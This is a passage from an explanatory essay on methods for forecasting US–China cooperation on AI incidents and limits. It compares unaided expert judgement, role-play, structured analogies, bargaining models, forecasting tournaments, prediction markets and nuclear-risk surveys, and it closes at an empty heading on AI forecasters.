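- Beijing refuses to discuss incidents unless Washington loosens its chip controls. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if trading safety for chips is all that Chinese officials want. Merely asking for chips is much weaker evidence, because a willing government would probably ask too.
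- Either government suspends the AI dialogue over an unrelated dispute, as Beijing did with military and climate talks in 2022.
- The White House stops American agencies from sharing testing methods, or Congress forbids it.

Some bad news should hardly change the forecast. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models and said Beijing was probably aware of it. China called the accusation "groundless," and within three weeks the two governments had agreed to the incident channel. Accusations like this are common whether or not an agreement is coming. The missing public record of a November session should also lower the forecast only slightly.

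How much to lower a forecast also depends on the level of commitment. If Beijing refused to let foreigners into its data centres, the chance of verified limits should fall. The chance of incident notices should barely change, because a government willing to send them might refuse inspectors just as firmly as one that was not, which would put the refusal's likelihood ratio close to 1.

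## Expert judgement, game theory, analogies and role-play compared

Governments usually turn base rates, arguments and signals into a prediction by asking an expert what will happen, which forecasting researchers call unaided judgement. In the 2000s Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School compared this with three alternatives: asking game theorists, having experts rate similar past cases, and having people act out the conflict. Students who acted out the conflicts predicted the real decision about twice as often as unaided experts did.

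### Eight disguised conflicts

Participants read a description of a real conflict, usually with the names changed, and picked the decision they thought most likely from a list of three to six. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, excluded the answers of anyone who correctly identified the case. Random choices would have been right 28% of the time on average.

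Experts using unaided judgement got 32% of their 106 forecasts right, and novices, mostly students, got 29% of 169 right. Experts with more experience or more confidence were no more accurate than the others, so an official can't get a better forecast by choosing the most senior or most certain expert.

Green and Armstrong also asked some novices to imagine 100 similar conflicts and say how many would end in each of the listed decisions. Their 89 sets of frequencies were no more accurate than 96 forecasts from novices who picked the decision they thought most likely. Green's later figures include these 185 extra forecasts, which is why novices average 31% in the table rather than 29%.

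| Conflict | Chance | Novices | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
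| Steel managers disagree about investing in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players made 105 forecasts and the game theorists 101, but forecasts of the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together, so the number of conflicts matters more. The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries (0.5^8), so luck is an unlikely explanation for these particular cases.

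Taking the most common answer improved the role-players' accuracy further. Their most common answer was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

Green also asked five people to rate how useful each listed decision would have been as a forecast, because if a company builds two steel plants, predicting one is better than predicting none. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6 out of 10, the game theorists' 4.3, and random choice 4.1. In three of the conflicts, including the one over the Euphrates, most of the raters thought that none of the listed decisions fully matched what happened, so the correct answer was open to dispute even with a known outcome and a fixed list of options.

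These results would surprise most people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, police educators and conflict managers what they expected. The median guesses were 30% for novices, 40% for role-players and 50% for game theorists.

### Why the experts and game theorists did badly

Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed 20 studies of expert performance and found that it was good in six, poor in nine and unclear in five, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of a later article by Wright. Experts did well in fields like weather forecasting, bridge and horse racing. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts perform well when the task falls within their professional experience and people can learn to do it well. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether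 they were right, but someone who predicts Chinese arms control policy may wait years for an answer, and by then the circumstances have usually changed.

However, the experiments disguised the names, so experts could not use what they knew about the people involved. A China specialist's main advantage is presumably knowledge of the officials in Beijing and how they have behaved before. The 32% therefore measures how well general expertise in conflicts works on a short description, and is much weaker evidence of how well people who have followed one government for decades can forecast its decisions.

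The game theorists' results are open to a similar objection. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, emailed 558 game theorists, and only 21 returned forecasts. Most of those who declined said they were too busy, but ten said that game theory didn't suit the problems or that the descriptions left out information they needed. Green found no evidence that the participants built formal models, so he tested the forecasts game theorists make when sent a problem, not game theory itself. Participants who spent longer on the task did no better, nor did those with more years in the field.

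Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, thinks the design favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, and their names would be published, whereas many of the students were in a class and may not have taken the exercise seriously. This is a fair point about motivation, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody built a model.

### Structured analogies

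Most experts already argue from past cases, but they tend to remember the ones that suit them. Someone who expects Beijing to refuse an offer thinks of the Baruch Plan, and someone who expects it to accept thinks of the zero option. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, propose a procedure that makes this harder:

1. An administrator describes the situation and lists the possible decisions.
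2. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible and notes whether they have direct experience of each.
3. The expert writes down how each case resembles the present one and how it differs, then rates the overall similarity, for example out of ten.
4. The expert matches the outcome of each case to one of the listed decisions.
5. The administrator derives the forecast. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, take the decision implied by each expert's top-rated case.

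The experts don't make the final prediction themselves, so they can't list three refusals and then forecast acceptance because this time feels different.

Suppose the question is whether China will publish a commitment to notify the United States of one defined type of AI incident. The listed decisions are that it publishes one, that it gives notice case by case without a commitment, or that it does neither. One expert's sheet might look like this:

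| Past case | Similarity | Matching decision |
|---|---|---|
| China and the United States both joined the 1986 convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents | 7 | Publishes a commitment |
| China declined new agreements on missile-launch notices but announced two tests | 6 | Gives notice case by case |
| China and the United States agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking | 4 | Publishes a commitment |

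This expert forecasts that China will publish a commitment. Another expert who swapped the top two ratings would forecast case-by-case notice instead, so a forecast based on one expert's sheet is fragile. If the top-rated cases of six out of ten experts point to a commitment, the starting estimate is 60%. But the experts should work separately, and the administrator should check whether all six chose the same case. If they all chose the nuclear accident convention, for example, their answers rest on only one analogy.

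In Green and Armstrong's tests on the eight conflicts, structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy was 60%, almost as high as with role-play. Working with colleagues didn't make experts' forecasts more accurate.

The 60% figure needs some caution because experts choose their own analogies. Those with direct experience of a similar case may know more, or may have been working on an easier conflict. Many people have been through a pay dispute, and even novices got the nurses' strike right 64% of the time, but very few people have negotiated a secret arms agreement with a hostile government. For AI incidents, the people with the most relevant experience are probably officials who have run military hotlines or nuclear notification schemes, and there aren't many of them.

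A later test by other researchers found a much smaller benefit. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) found that structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgement. In Green and Armstrong's tests, accuracy rose from 32% to 46%, a relative improvement of about 44%. The comparison isn't exact, because the later test was of forecasts of the impact of unusual events, not the decisions of parties to a conflict. It also found that groups of experts who talked to each other improved accuracy by 54%, which is hard to reconcile with Green and Armstrong's finding that collaboration made no difference.

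*Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) is more encouraging. It found that training in structured analogies improved forecasters' performance. Structured analogies seem likely to help somewhat, but a forecaster shouldn't count on a gain of 14 percentage points.

### Simulated interaction

Role-play can mean one person imagining what a rival would do. In simulated interaction, several people play the different parties and negotiate with each other, and their decision is the forecast. Green ran his sessions roughly as follows:

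1. He prepared a description of the conflict, a role for each main person, and the list of possible decisions.
2. He gave each player one role and told them to adopt it before reading the description.
3. The players formed groups with one person in each role. The nurses' dispute had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator.
4. Each group met, with private conversations allowed, until it reached a decision or ran out of time. This usually took an hour or less.
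5. The players recorded the decision, or the one they thought they would have reached with more time.

New groups then repeated the exercise. In the steel case, 17 groups of ten students played a company's senior managers. For eight groups, Green gave suitable roles to students who called themselves natural leaders or good with numbers, and five of the eight were right. Five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles were also right, so careful casting made little difference.

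For the AI incident question, each group could have six players: a Treasury official, a White House adviser and an intelligence officer for the United States, and a vice premier, a diplomat and a technology regulator for China. The American team offers a text under which each country would notify the other if an AI system escaped its operators and attacked foreign networks. The Chinese team can accept, propose changes, keep talking or refuse. Suppose both sides agree to publish such a text in seven of twelve groups, which gives a raw forecast of 58%. With only twelve groups, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 32% to 81%, even if the role-play copied the real negotiation perfectly.

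For an official deciding whether to make an offer, role-play also avoids annulled conditional questions. The organiser can have twelve groups start with a public offer made without warning, and another twelve start after private talks. If seven of the first twelve groups accept and ten of the second twelve do, the official has some evidence that private talks are worth arranging.

The roles need careful writing. If the Chinese regulator's sheet says that Washington can't be trusted, most groups will probably refuse, and the result will only reflect the opinion of whoever wrote the sheet. A better sheet would describe the regulator's responsibilities, who the regulator answers to, and what has happened so far. Having a sceptic and an optimist each write a full set of roles would also help show whether the results depend on the writer.

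Nobody knows exactly why role-play did so well in the experiments. The most likely reason is that it's hard to work out alone how one party's move will change another's, and how the first will then respond, whereas people role-playing together do this without trying. Wright suggested that acting out a conflict also lets people draw on their own experience of quarrels, which doesn't seem relevant when they only read about someone else's.

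Armstrong gives an example in which role-play would have been useful without being strictly right. The International Institute of Forecasters was negotiating royalties for its journal with the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-play gave 42%. Both methods rated agreement as more likely, but the contract was cancelled. Role-play had the better Brier score (0.34, against 0.77 for unaided judgement), and someone who had seen the 42% forecast would have had good reason to take precautions.

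Decision-makers may not believe the result of a role-play, though. Managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before a change in the market, but ignored the outcome because it contradicted their beliefs about how the market would behave. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future" and that the company had suffered for ignoring it.

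### How far the results apply to governments

Only one of the eight conflicts was between states. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries were massing troops on the border. Saudi Arabia invited them to talks. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water, which is what happened.

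Nine of the ten role-playing groups forecast this dispute correctly, as did six of eight game theorists. Experts using unaided judgement got four of eight forecasts right. The experts did worse, but eight forecasts of one dispute can't establish much. The gap between the role-players and the game theorists is even weaker evidence, since role-play would lead by at least that much about 41% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

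The Euphrates dispute also differs from AI cooperation in that it was a crisis that needed an answer soon, so an hour's negotiation could imitate it reasonably well. The zero option took six years and spanned three changes of Soviet leader, which students could not have reproduced in an afternoon. Simulated interaction should therefore work best for questions with near deadlines, such as whether Beijing will accept a particular text at the next summit. It is probably much weaker for predicting whether the two countries will have verified limits by 2035.

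Culture may matter too. In most of the experiments, students played people from countries broadly like their own. American students playing members of the Chinese Politburo would be guessing at how such people talk to each other, as well as at what they want. Former Chinese officials or scholars of Chinese politics might do better, but nobody has shown this, and finding enough of them for twelve groups would be difficult. (Some researchers now have language models play the governments instead.)

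In six of the eight conflicts, the organisers wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended, so they could make sure it included what really happened. Someone forecasting a live negotiation can't be sure their list includes the eventual outcome. Before the Shenzhen summit, few people would have listed "one government announces an understanding on military AI that the other never confirms".

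The people who favoured role-play also designed and ran most of the tests. Armstrong acknowledges that the researchers had a hypothesis beforehand, which could have unintentionally influenced participants, and he asks someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. He also says that, with the editor's permission, he promised Green before the reviews were in that the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept his paper if he responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. Armstrong made the promise because he expected reviewers to reject a paper that challenged their beliefs.

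The journal published several critics alongside the paper. Gary Bolton objected to how Green had tested game theory, and argued that designing a role-play takes some knowledge of game theory. Others suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that none of this threatened his conclusion, and he later added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on these, compared with 63% for the role-players. This answers the complaint about the choice of conflicts reasonably well, but it came from the same researcher using the same method. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on a large set of disputes between governments.

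Forecasters will probably do best by running more than one method. Green and colleagues recommend combining forecasts when it's unclear which method suits the problem. They cite a review of 30 studies in which the error of combined forecasts was 12% lower than the average error of their components. If an expert puts the chance of cooperation at 20%, structured analogies give 60% and role-play gives 58%, the simple average is 46%. The disagreement is also useful because it gives the forecaster a reason to ask the expert what the role-players were missing.

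### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has developed a formal model that meets the main objection to Green's test of game theorists. The model divides a government into the groups that compete to set its policy. Experts give each group a number for its position on a scale of possible outcomes, its influence, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with others. A computer program then calculates a forecast from these numbers.

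Take the Chinese decision on AI incident notices. The scale runs from 0 (no notices) to 100 (full details of every serious incident). A general promise to talk in an emergency is 30, and a commitment to report one defined type of incident is 50. All the numbers here are invented:

| Group | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security ministry | 10 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
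| AI companies | 30 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Technology regulators | 50 | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Party leadership | 60 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Foreign ministry | 70 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

The leadership is the most powerful group but has other priorities, so it counts for less here than the security ministry. The weights add up to 150. Counting up from the lowest position, the total weight passes 75 at the technology regulators, so their position of 50 is the weighted median. A proposal at 50 would beat any alternative if the groups voted with these weights. The weighted average is slightly lower, at 44.

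The model then lets the groups put pressure on each other. For every pair, the program estimates whether one would gain by challenging the other. In simplified form, the chance that a challenge succeeds is

$$q = (1 - s) + sP$$

Here $s$ is the salience of the issue to the challenged group, and $P$ is the challenger's share of the support. The $1 - s$ term accounts for groups that care little about the issue, which often give way without a fight.

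If the security ministry challenges the regulators, the leadership and the foreign ministry side with the regulators, whose position is closer to theirs. The AI companies are halfway between the two sides, so they stay out. The security ministry has 40 of the 138 units of weight involved, or 29%, and its chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.29, or about 57%. If the regulators challenge the security ministry instead, their chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.71, or about 86%. The security ministry is in the weaker position and may prefer to compromise. If it moves from 10 to 40, the average rises from 44 to 52, while the median stays at 50. The program repeats this for several rounds until the groups stop gaining from moving. The median at that point is the prediction, which is that China agrees to report one defined type of incident.

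The full model also estimates each group's attitude to risk and its beliefs about the others, and a newer version adds how determined each group is to hold its position. The forecast still depends on the experts' numbers. If the leadership's real position is 20 instead of 60, the median in the table falls from 50 to 30, and China offers only to talk in an emergency. A forecaster who sees a one-in-three chance that the leadership is at 20, and assumes everything else is right, would put the chance of a real commitment from China at about 67%. Since both governments have to agree, the forecaster would need to do the same for Washington.

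### What Feder reported from the CIA

The CIA began using the model in October 1982 through a company called Policon, and later built its own version, Factions. Stanley Feder, who worked on both at the agency, described the results in *Factions and Policon*, a since-declassified 1987 article for its internal journal. By then, analysts had applied the method to scores of questions in more than 30 countries, including what policy Beijing would adopt on Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank.

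Feder reported that the model's forecasts were accurate about 90% of the time. He gave the analysts' ordinary forecasts about the same score, which people who cite the 90% figure often leave out. The model's advantage was precision. By Feder's account, it predicted the specific policy, rather than only its general direction, about twice as often as the analysts did. He also described cases in which the model was right and the analysts who had supplied its numbers were wrong.

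The CIA analysts were right 90% of the time, compared with 32% for Green and Armstrong's experts. The analysts knew the countries they were writing about, which probably helped, but their questions may also have been much easier. If governments keep their existing policy nine times out of ten, always predicting no change will be right 90% of the time. Feder's article gives no score for guessing or for always predicting no change, so the 90% is no evidence that either the model or the analysts had much skill. The claim that the model hit the bull's-eye twice as often is more interesting because it compares two methods on similar questions, but it depends on who decided what counted as a bull's-eye. Feder helped run the programme and later sold political forecasts as a consultant, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

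Many of the model's other forecasts were for paying clients or the government, and outsiders can't check them. But Bueno de Mesquita has published some predictions in advance. In 1984, for example, he named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the likely successors to Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, five years before Khomeini died and they took power. He has also described failures, including a forecast that President Bill Clinton's health care reform would get through Congress. He blamed that error on the indictment of Dan Rostenkowski, a congressman whose support was crucial. The model can't predict that an important person will suddenly leave, or that someone like Gorbachev will arrive.

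The best public test used decisions of the European Union. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues asked experts what position each government took on 162 disputed issues and how much it cared about them, then compared competing models' predictions with the resulting laws. A simple weighted average of the positions did better than Bueno de Mesquita's challenge model. In 2011 he published tests on the same data in which a newer version of his model did better than the old one, but he already knew the outcomes.

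EU governments also negotiate constantly and have a strong habit of compromise, which favours forecasts based on an average of their positions. Two rivals deciding whether to sign an agreement may have no such habit, and neither can choose an average of "accept" and "refuse". A forecaster without the software could still fill in a table like the one above and calculate both the median and the average in an afternoon. Filling in the table also requires an expert who says "China will refuse" to say which group in Beijing would block the offer and how much that group cares.

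## Tournaments, prediction markets and AI forecasters

Green's role-players faced only eight conflicts in his main test, and outsiders can't check most of Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has tested political forecasts on a much larger scale. In the 1980s he began asking experts to put numbers on their predictions, which he then checked against what happened, in some cases decades later.

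### Tetlock's experts

When Tetlock published his main results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. A typical question listed three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields.

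Experts did little better in their own fields than outsiders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts also had trouble beating a simple rule that extrapolates base rates, particularly on changes of leader, economic indicators and changes of policy. This is discouraging for anyone forecasting whether a rival will accept an offer, since accepting usually means changing policy.

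Tetlock denies that his study showed experts doing no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as commentators often say, and in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* he calls it dangerous to ignore experts completely. The study also gave the experts little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, so nobody could win or lose in public. Among the experts, "foxes", who were comfortable with ambiguity and competing explanations, did better than "hedgehogs", who wanted a settled answer.

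Tetlock became interested in forecasting through arguments about the Soviet Union. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, he recalls that American liberals and conservatives each had views that implied predictions about how Moscow would react to American policy. According to Brand's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), liberals were sure that Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later collapsed, political advisers on both sides explained away their wrong predictions and kept their theories.

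Two excuses were especially common among the experts Tetlock studied: the outcome they had predicted almost happened, or it would still happen eventually. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point out that hardliners nearly took over in August 1991. Anyone who predicts that China will accept limits on AI, but sets no deadline, can use the second excuse.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

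Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, when he asked 47 people to estimate the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen had worked on nuclear weapons or proliferation, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

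| Subject | Experts' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Against base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | Experts won clearly over 10 and 25 years, generalists mostly won by a little |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | Both groups won |

Expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons but made no significant difference in forecasting borders. Beating the base rates was harder than it sounds, because Tetlock and his co-authors calculated them from what happened in the years being forecast, which nobody could have known in advance.

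The nuclear experts were selective in their warnings. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006.

Tetlock and colleagues think nuclear proliferation may be easier to forecast than border changes, partly because the principles of bomb engineering are better understood than those of border politics. They also suggest that a few questions could reproduce most of the experts' answers: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could change its mind. A forecaster could write a similar list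 for AI.

The result depends on very few events, since only three countries changed status. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting. The answer scale had steps of 10 points, so people rounded many small risks down to zero.

The study also didn't cover how any government would respond to an offer. Libya, for example, counted as a country that didn't get the bomb. An expert who gave it a low chance because its engineers were incompetent scored as well as one who foresaw the 2003 deal. The study is decent evidence that specialists can judge which governments are likely to want a weapon and be able to build it, but weaker evidence that they can tell which would give it up in a deal.

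It found that most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their numbers for later deadlines by less than a constant chance per period would imply. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). The same reasoning applies to any forecast with several deadlines. An analyst who gives verified limits a 10% chance by 2031 and 12% by 2051 is implicitly predicting that the chance nearly disappears after 2031, and should have a reason for it.

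### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, started a tournament for five university-based teams. Each team recruited its own forecasters and submitted probabilities on questions the agencies had chosen, such as whether Chinese and Japanese forces would clash in the East China Sea. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. As with the CIA's 90%, that figure means little without knowing how often the obvious answer was correct. The comparisons with other forecasters are more informative. The method beat the plain average of forecasts from an untrained control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

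The project assigned most of its forecasters to different conditions at random, so it could estimate what each part of its approach contributed:

- Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of its advantage over the other teams.
- A training module of about 45 minutes improved accuracy by around 10%. It taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.
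- Working in teams or trading in a prediction market added about 10% compared with working alone.
- Better ways of combining the forecasts added another 35% over a plain average. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

After the first year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, and put them into five elite teams. It called them superforecasters. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give second-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. They use Brier's original scale, so the table halves their figures. (The conversion is exact only for yes-or-no questions, which most of these were.)

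| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, so untrained people working alone were barely better than that in the first week. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describe the 743 tournament participants they studied as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week as untrained people working alone did in the last. This early advantage is probably the tournament's most useful result for a government that has to decide on an offer months before the answer is known.

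*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions. Their success wasn't just luck, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average in the second year. But the project didn't choose them at random, and it changed their working conditions at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working in a team of keen and able people.

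The headline scores combine results from questions on oil prices, elections, wars and many other topics, so they don't show how well the project did on treaties or negotiations, which could easily be harder to forecast. The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, and 418 at most.

### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

Extremizing means pushing the average forecast towards 0 or 1. If everyone says 70%, for example, the extremized forecast might be 84%. The combined forecast can be more confident than the individual ones because people who know different things each leave out what the others know.

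Suppose three forecasters start at 50% on whether Beijing will accept an offer. One learns that the Chinese foreign ministry is in favour, another that the AI companies are, and the third that the leadership wants a successful summit. Each piece of news is independent and raises that person's forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93%. The average forecast of 70% is therefore too cautious, though it would be right if all three had read the same newspaper article.

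A simple formula for extremizing an average forecast $\bar{p}$ is:

$$p^{*} = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,a}}{\bar{p}^{\,a} + (1-\bar{p})^{a}}$$

An $a$ of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and an $a$ of 2 raises an average of 70% to 84%. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that the adjustment should be larger when the forecasters' viewpoints are more diverse.

The formula always pushes forecasts away from 50%, which can be a serious mistake for an unlikely event. Suppose similar offers succeed 10% of the time, and three analysts with separate information each raise their forecast from 10% to 20%. With $a$ at 2, the formula lowers the 20% forecast to 6%, even though each analyst found a reason to raise it. Combining their evidence from the 10% starting point gives odds of about 1.27 to 1, or 56%.

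A method that Tetlock and his co-authors used on the nuclear and border questions avoids this by starting from the base rate and measuring how far each forecaster moved from it. It worked best for 5- and 10-year forecasts. Plain averaging did slightly better on 25-year forecasts, perhaps because at that range people disagree mostly at random and have little private knowledge to combine. A forecaster with only three or four analysts should probably ask them why they moved from the base rate before combining their estimates.

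### Intelligence analysts and markets

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found much better performance than Tetlock's early work would suggest. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they would have scored better with probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

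Senior Canadian analysts did better than junior ones, whereas Green found no benefit from experience in his disguised conflicts. The Canadians knew which countries they were writing about, so their experience helped. Experience can also get in the way. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock repeated a remark by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that analysts new to the case were the quickest to see East Germany falling apart and veterans were the slowest. This is one anecdote, while the Canadian finding is based on 1,514 forecasts, but the surprises that matter most in diplomacy may be more like East Germany's collapse than the events covered in an ordinary week's report.

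The Canadian results don't prove that intelligence analysts forecast better than Tetlock's experts, because the two groups answered different questions. Analysts largely choose what to predict, and their reports can contain many safe predictions, such as that a government will survive the next six months.

Comparisons of superforecasters with intelligence analysts usually rely on the claim that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secrets by 30%. *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (Goldstein et al., 2015) compared the Good Judgment Project with an internal market in which intelligence staff traded on the same questions. The project's best method had about a third less error than the market. But that method used a carefully tuned formula, while the market had little trading, so the result reflects how the forecasts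 were combined as much as who made them.

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the tournament either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities directly. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But forecasts from teams that stated probabilities were more accurate than the market prices after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better track records, and corrected for underconfidence. The teams' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

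An official who has both a plain average of colleagues' forecasts and a price from a busy market should therefore lean towards the market. This doesn't help much with a market as small as Polymarket's on the AI safety channel, because the tournament's markets had hundreds of assigned traders.

### The nuclear-risk survey

Superforecasters and subject experts sometimes give very different answers, and it can be impossible to find out who is right. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

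Waiting until 2045 probably won't settle the disagreement. The superforecasters gave a 99% chance that no catastrophe would happen by then, and the experts gave 95%. If none happens, the ratio of 1.04 between these would leave someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right only 51% sure that the superforecasters were. The superforecasters' better record on short-term questions is some reason to trust them, but nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars.

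The same survey also asked a question closer to forecasting cooperation, which was whether governments would set up a secure crisis communications network that every nuclear-armed state would join. On a timetable that assumed a decision within three years, the median expert gave this a 15% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 10%. With $500 million of funding, the figures rose to 25% and 18%. The two groups disagreed much less about whether governments would cooperate than about whether the world would suffer a catastrophe.

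These figures shouldn't serve as a base rate for an AI channel between two governments, because all nine nuclear-armed states would have had to join the network, including rivals such as India and Pakistan, and North Korea and the United States. Williams and her colleagues also had very few participants from East Asia. But most participants took the work seriously, and the median person spent nine hours on the two surveys.

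### Carnegie's warning about rare events

In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Kwong, Bartoux and Acton found much wider disagreement. At their three workshops in 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters read about imaginary crises, each of which had already killed 25 people. The participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage of escalation to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state.

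In one scenario involving China, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis started afresh every second, the highest estimate would imply a war after 11 seconds on average, and the lowest would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Estimates didn't depend on whether a participant was a forecaster or a nuclear expert.

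Some of this comes from multiplying probabilities. Five steps at 10% each give a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five, while five steps at 1% each give 1 in 10 billion. Suppose, similarly, that verified limits on AI require five steps: serious talks, an agreed definition, a workable method of inspection, approval in Washington and approval in Beijing. Neither 50% nor 20% sounds extreme as the chance of a single step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, but 50% for each step gives an overall chance of 3%, and 20% gives 0.03%.

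The participants were also surprisingly sure how a war would come about. On average, each participant's estimates implied a 70 to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular sequence of steps out of sixteen. Yet participants disagreed about which sequence was most likely, picking at least five different ones for each scenario. A diplomat who is certain that a deal will come through the two militaries, or certain that it will come through trade talks, may be overconfident in the same way.

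Kwong and colleagues think the deeper problem is that forecasters have almost no cases to learn from, since only one war has involved the use of nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker against forecasts of talks, statements and alert channels, because rivals agree to these fairly often and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. It applies almost fully to verified limits on AI, which no two governments have accepted. A forecaster can still say that such limits are unlikely in the next year, but choosing between a probability of 0.5% and one of 3% is mostly guesswork.

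### AI forecasters

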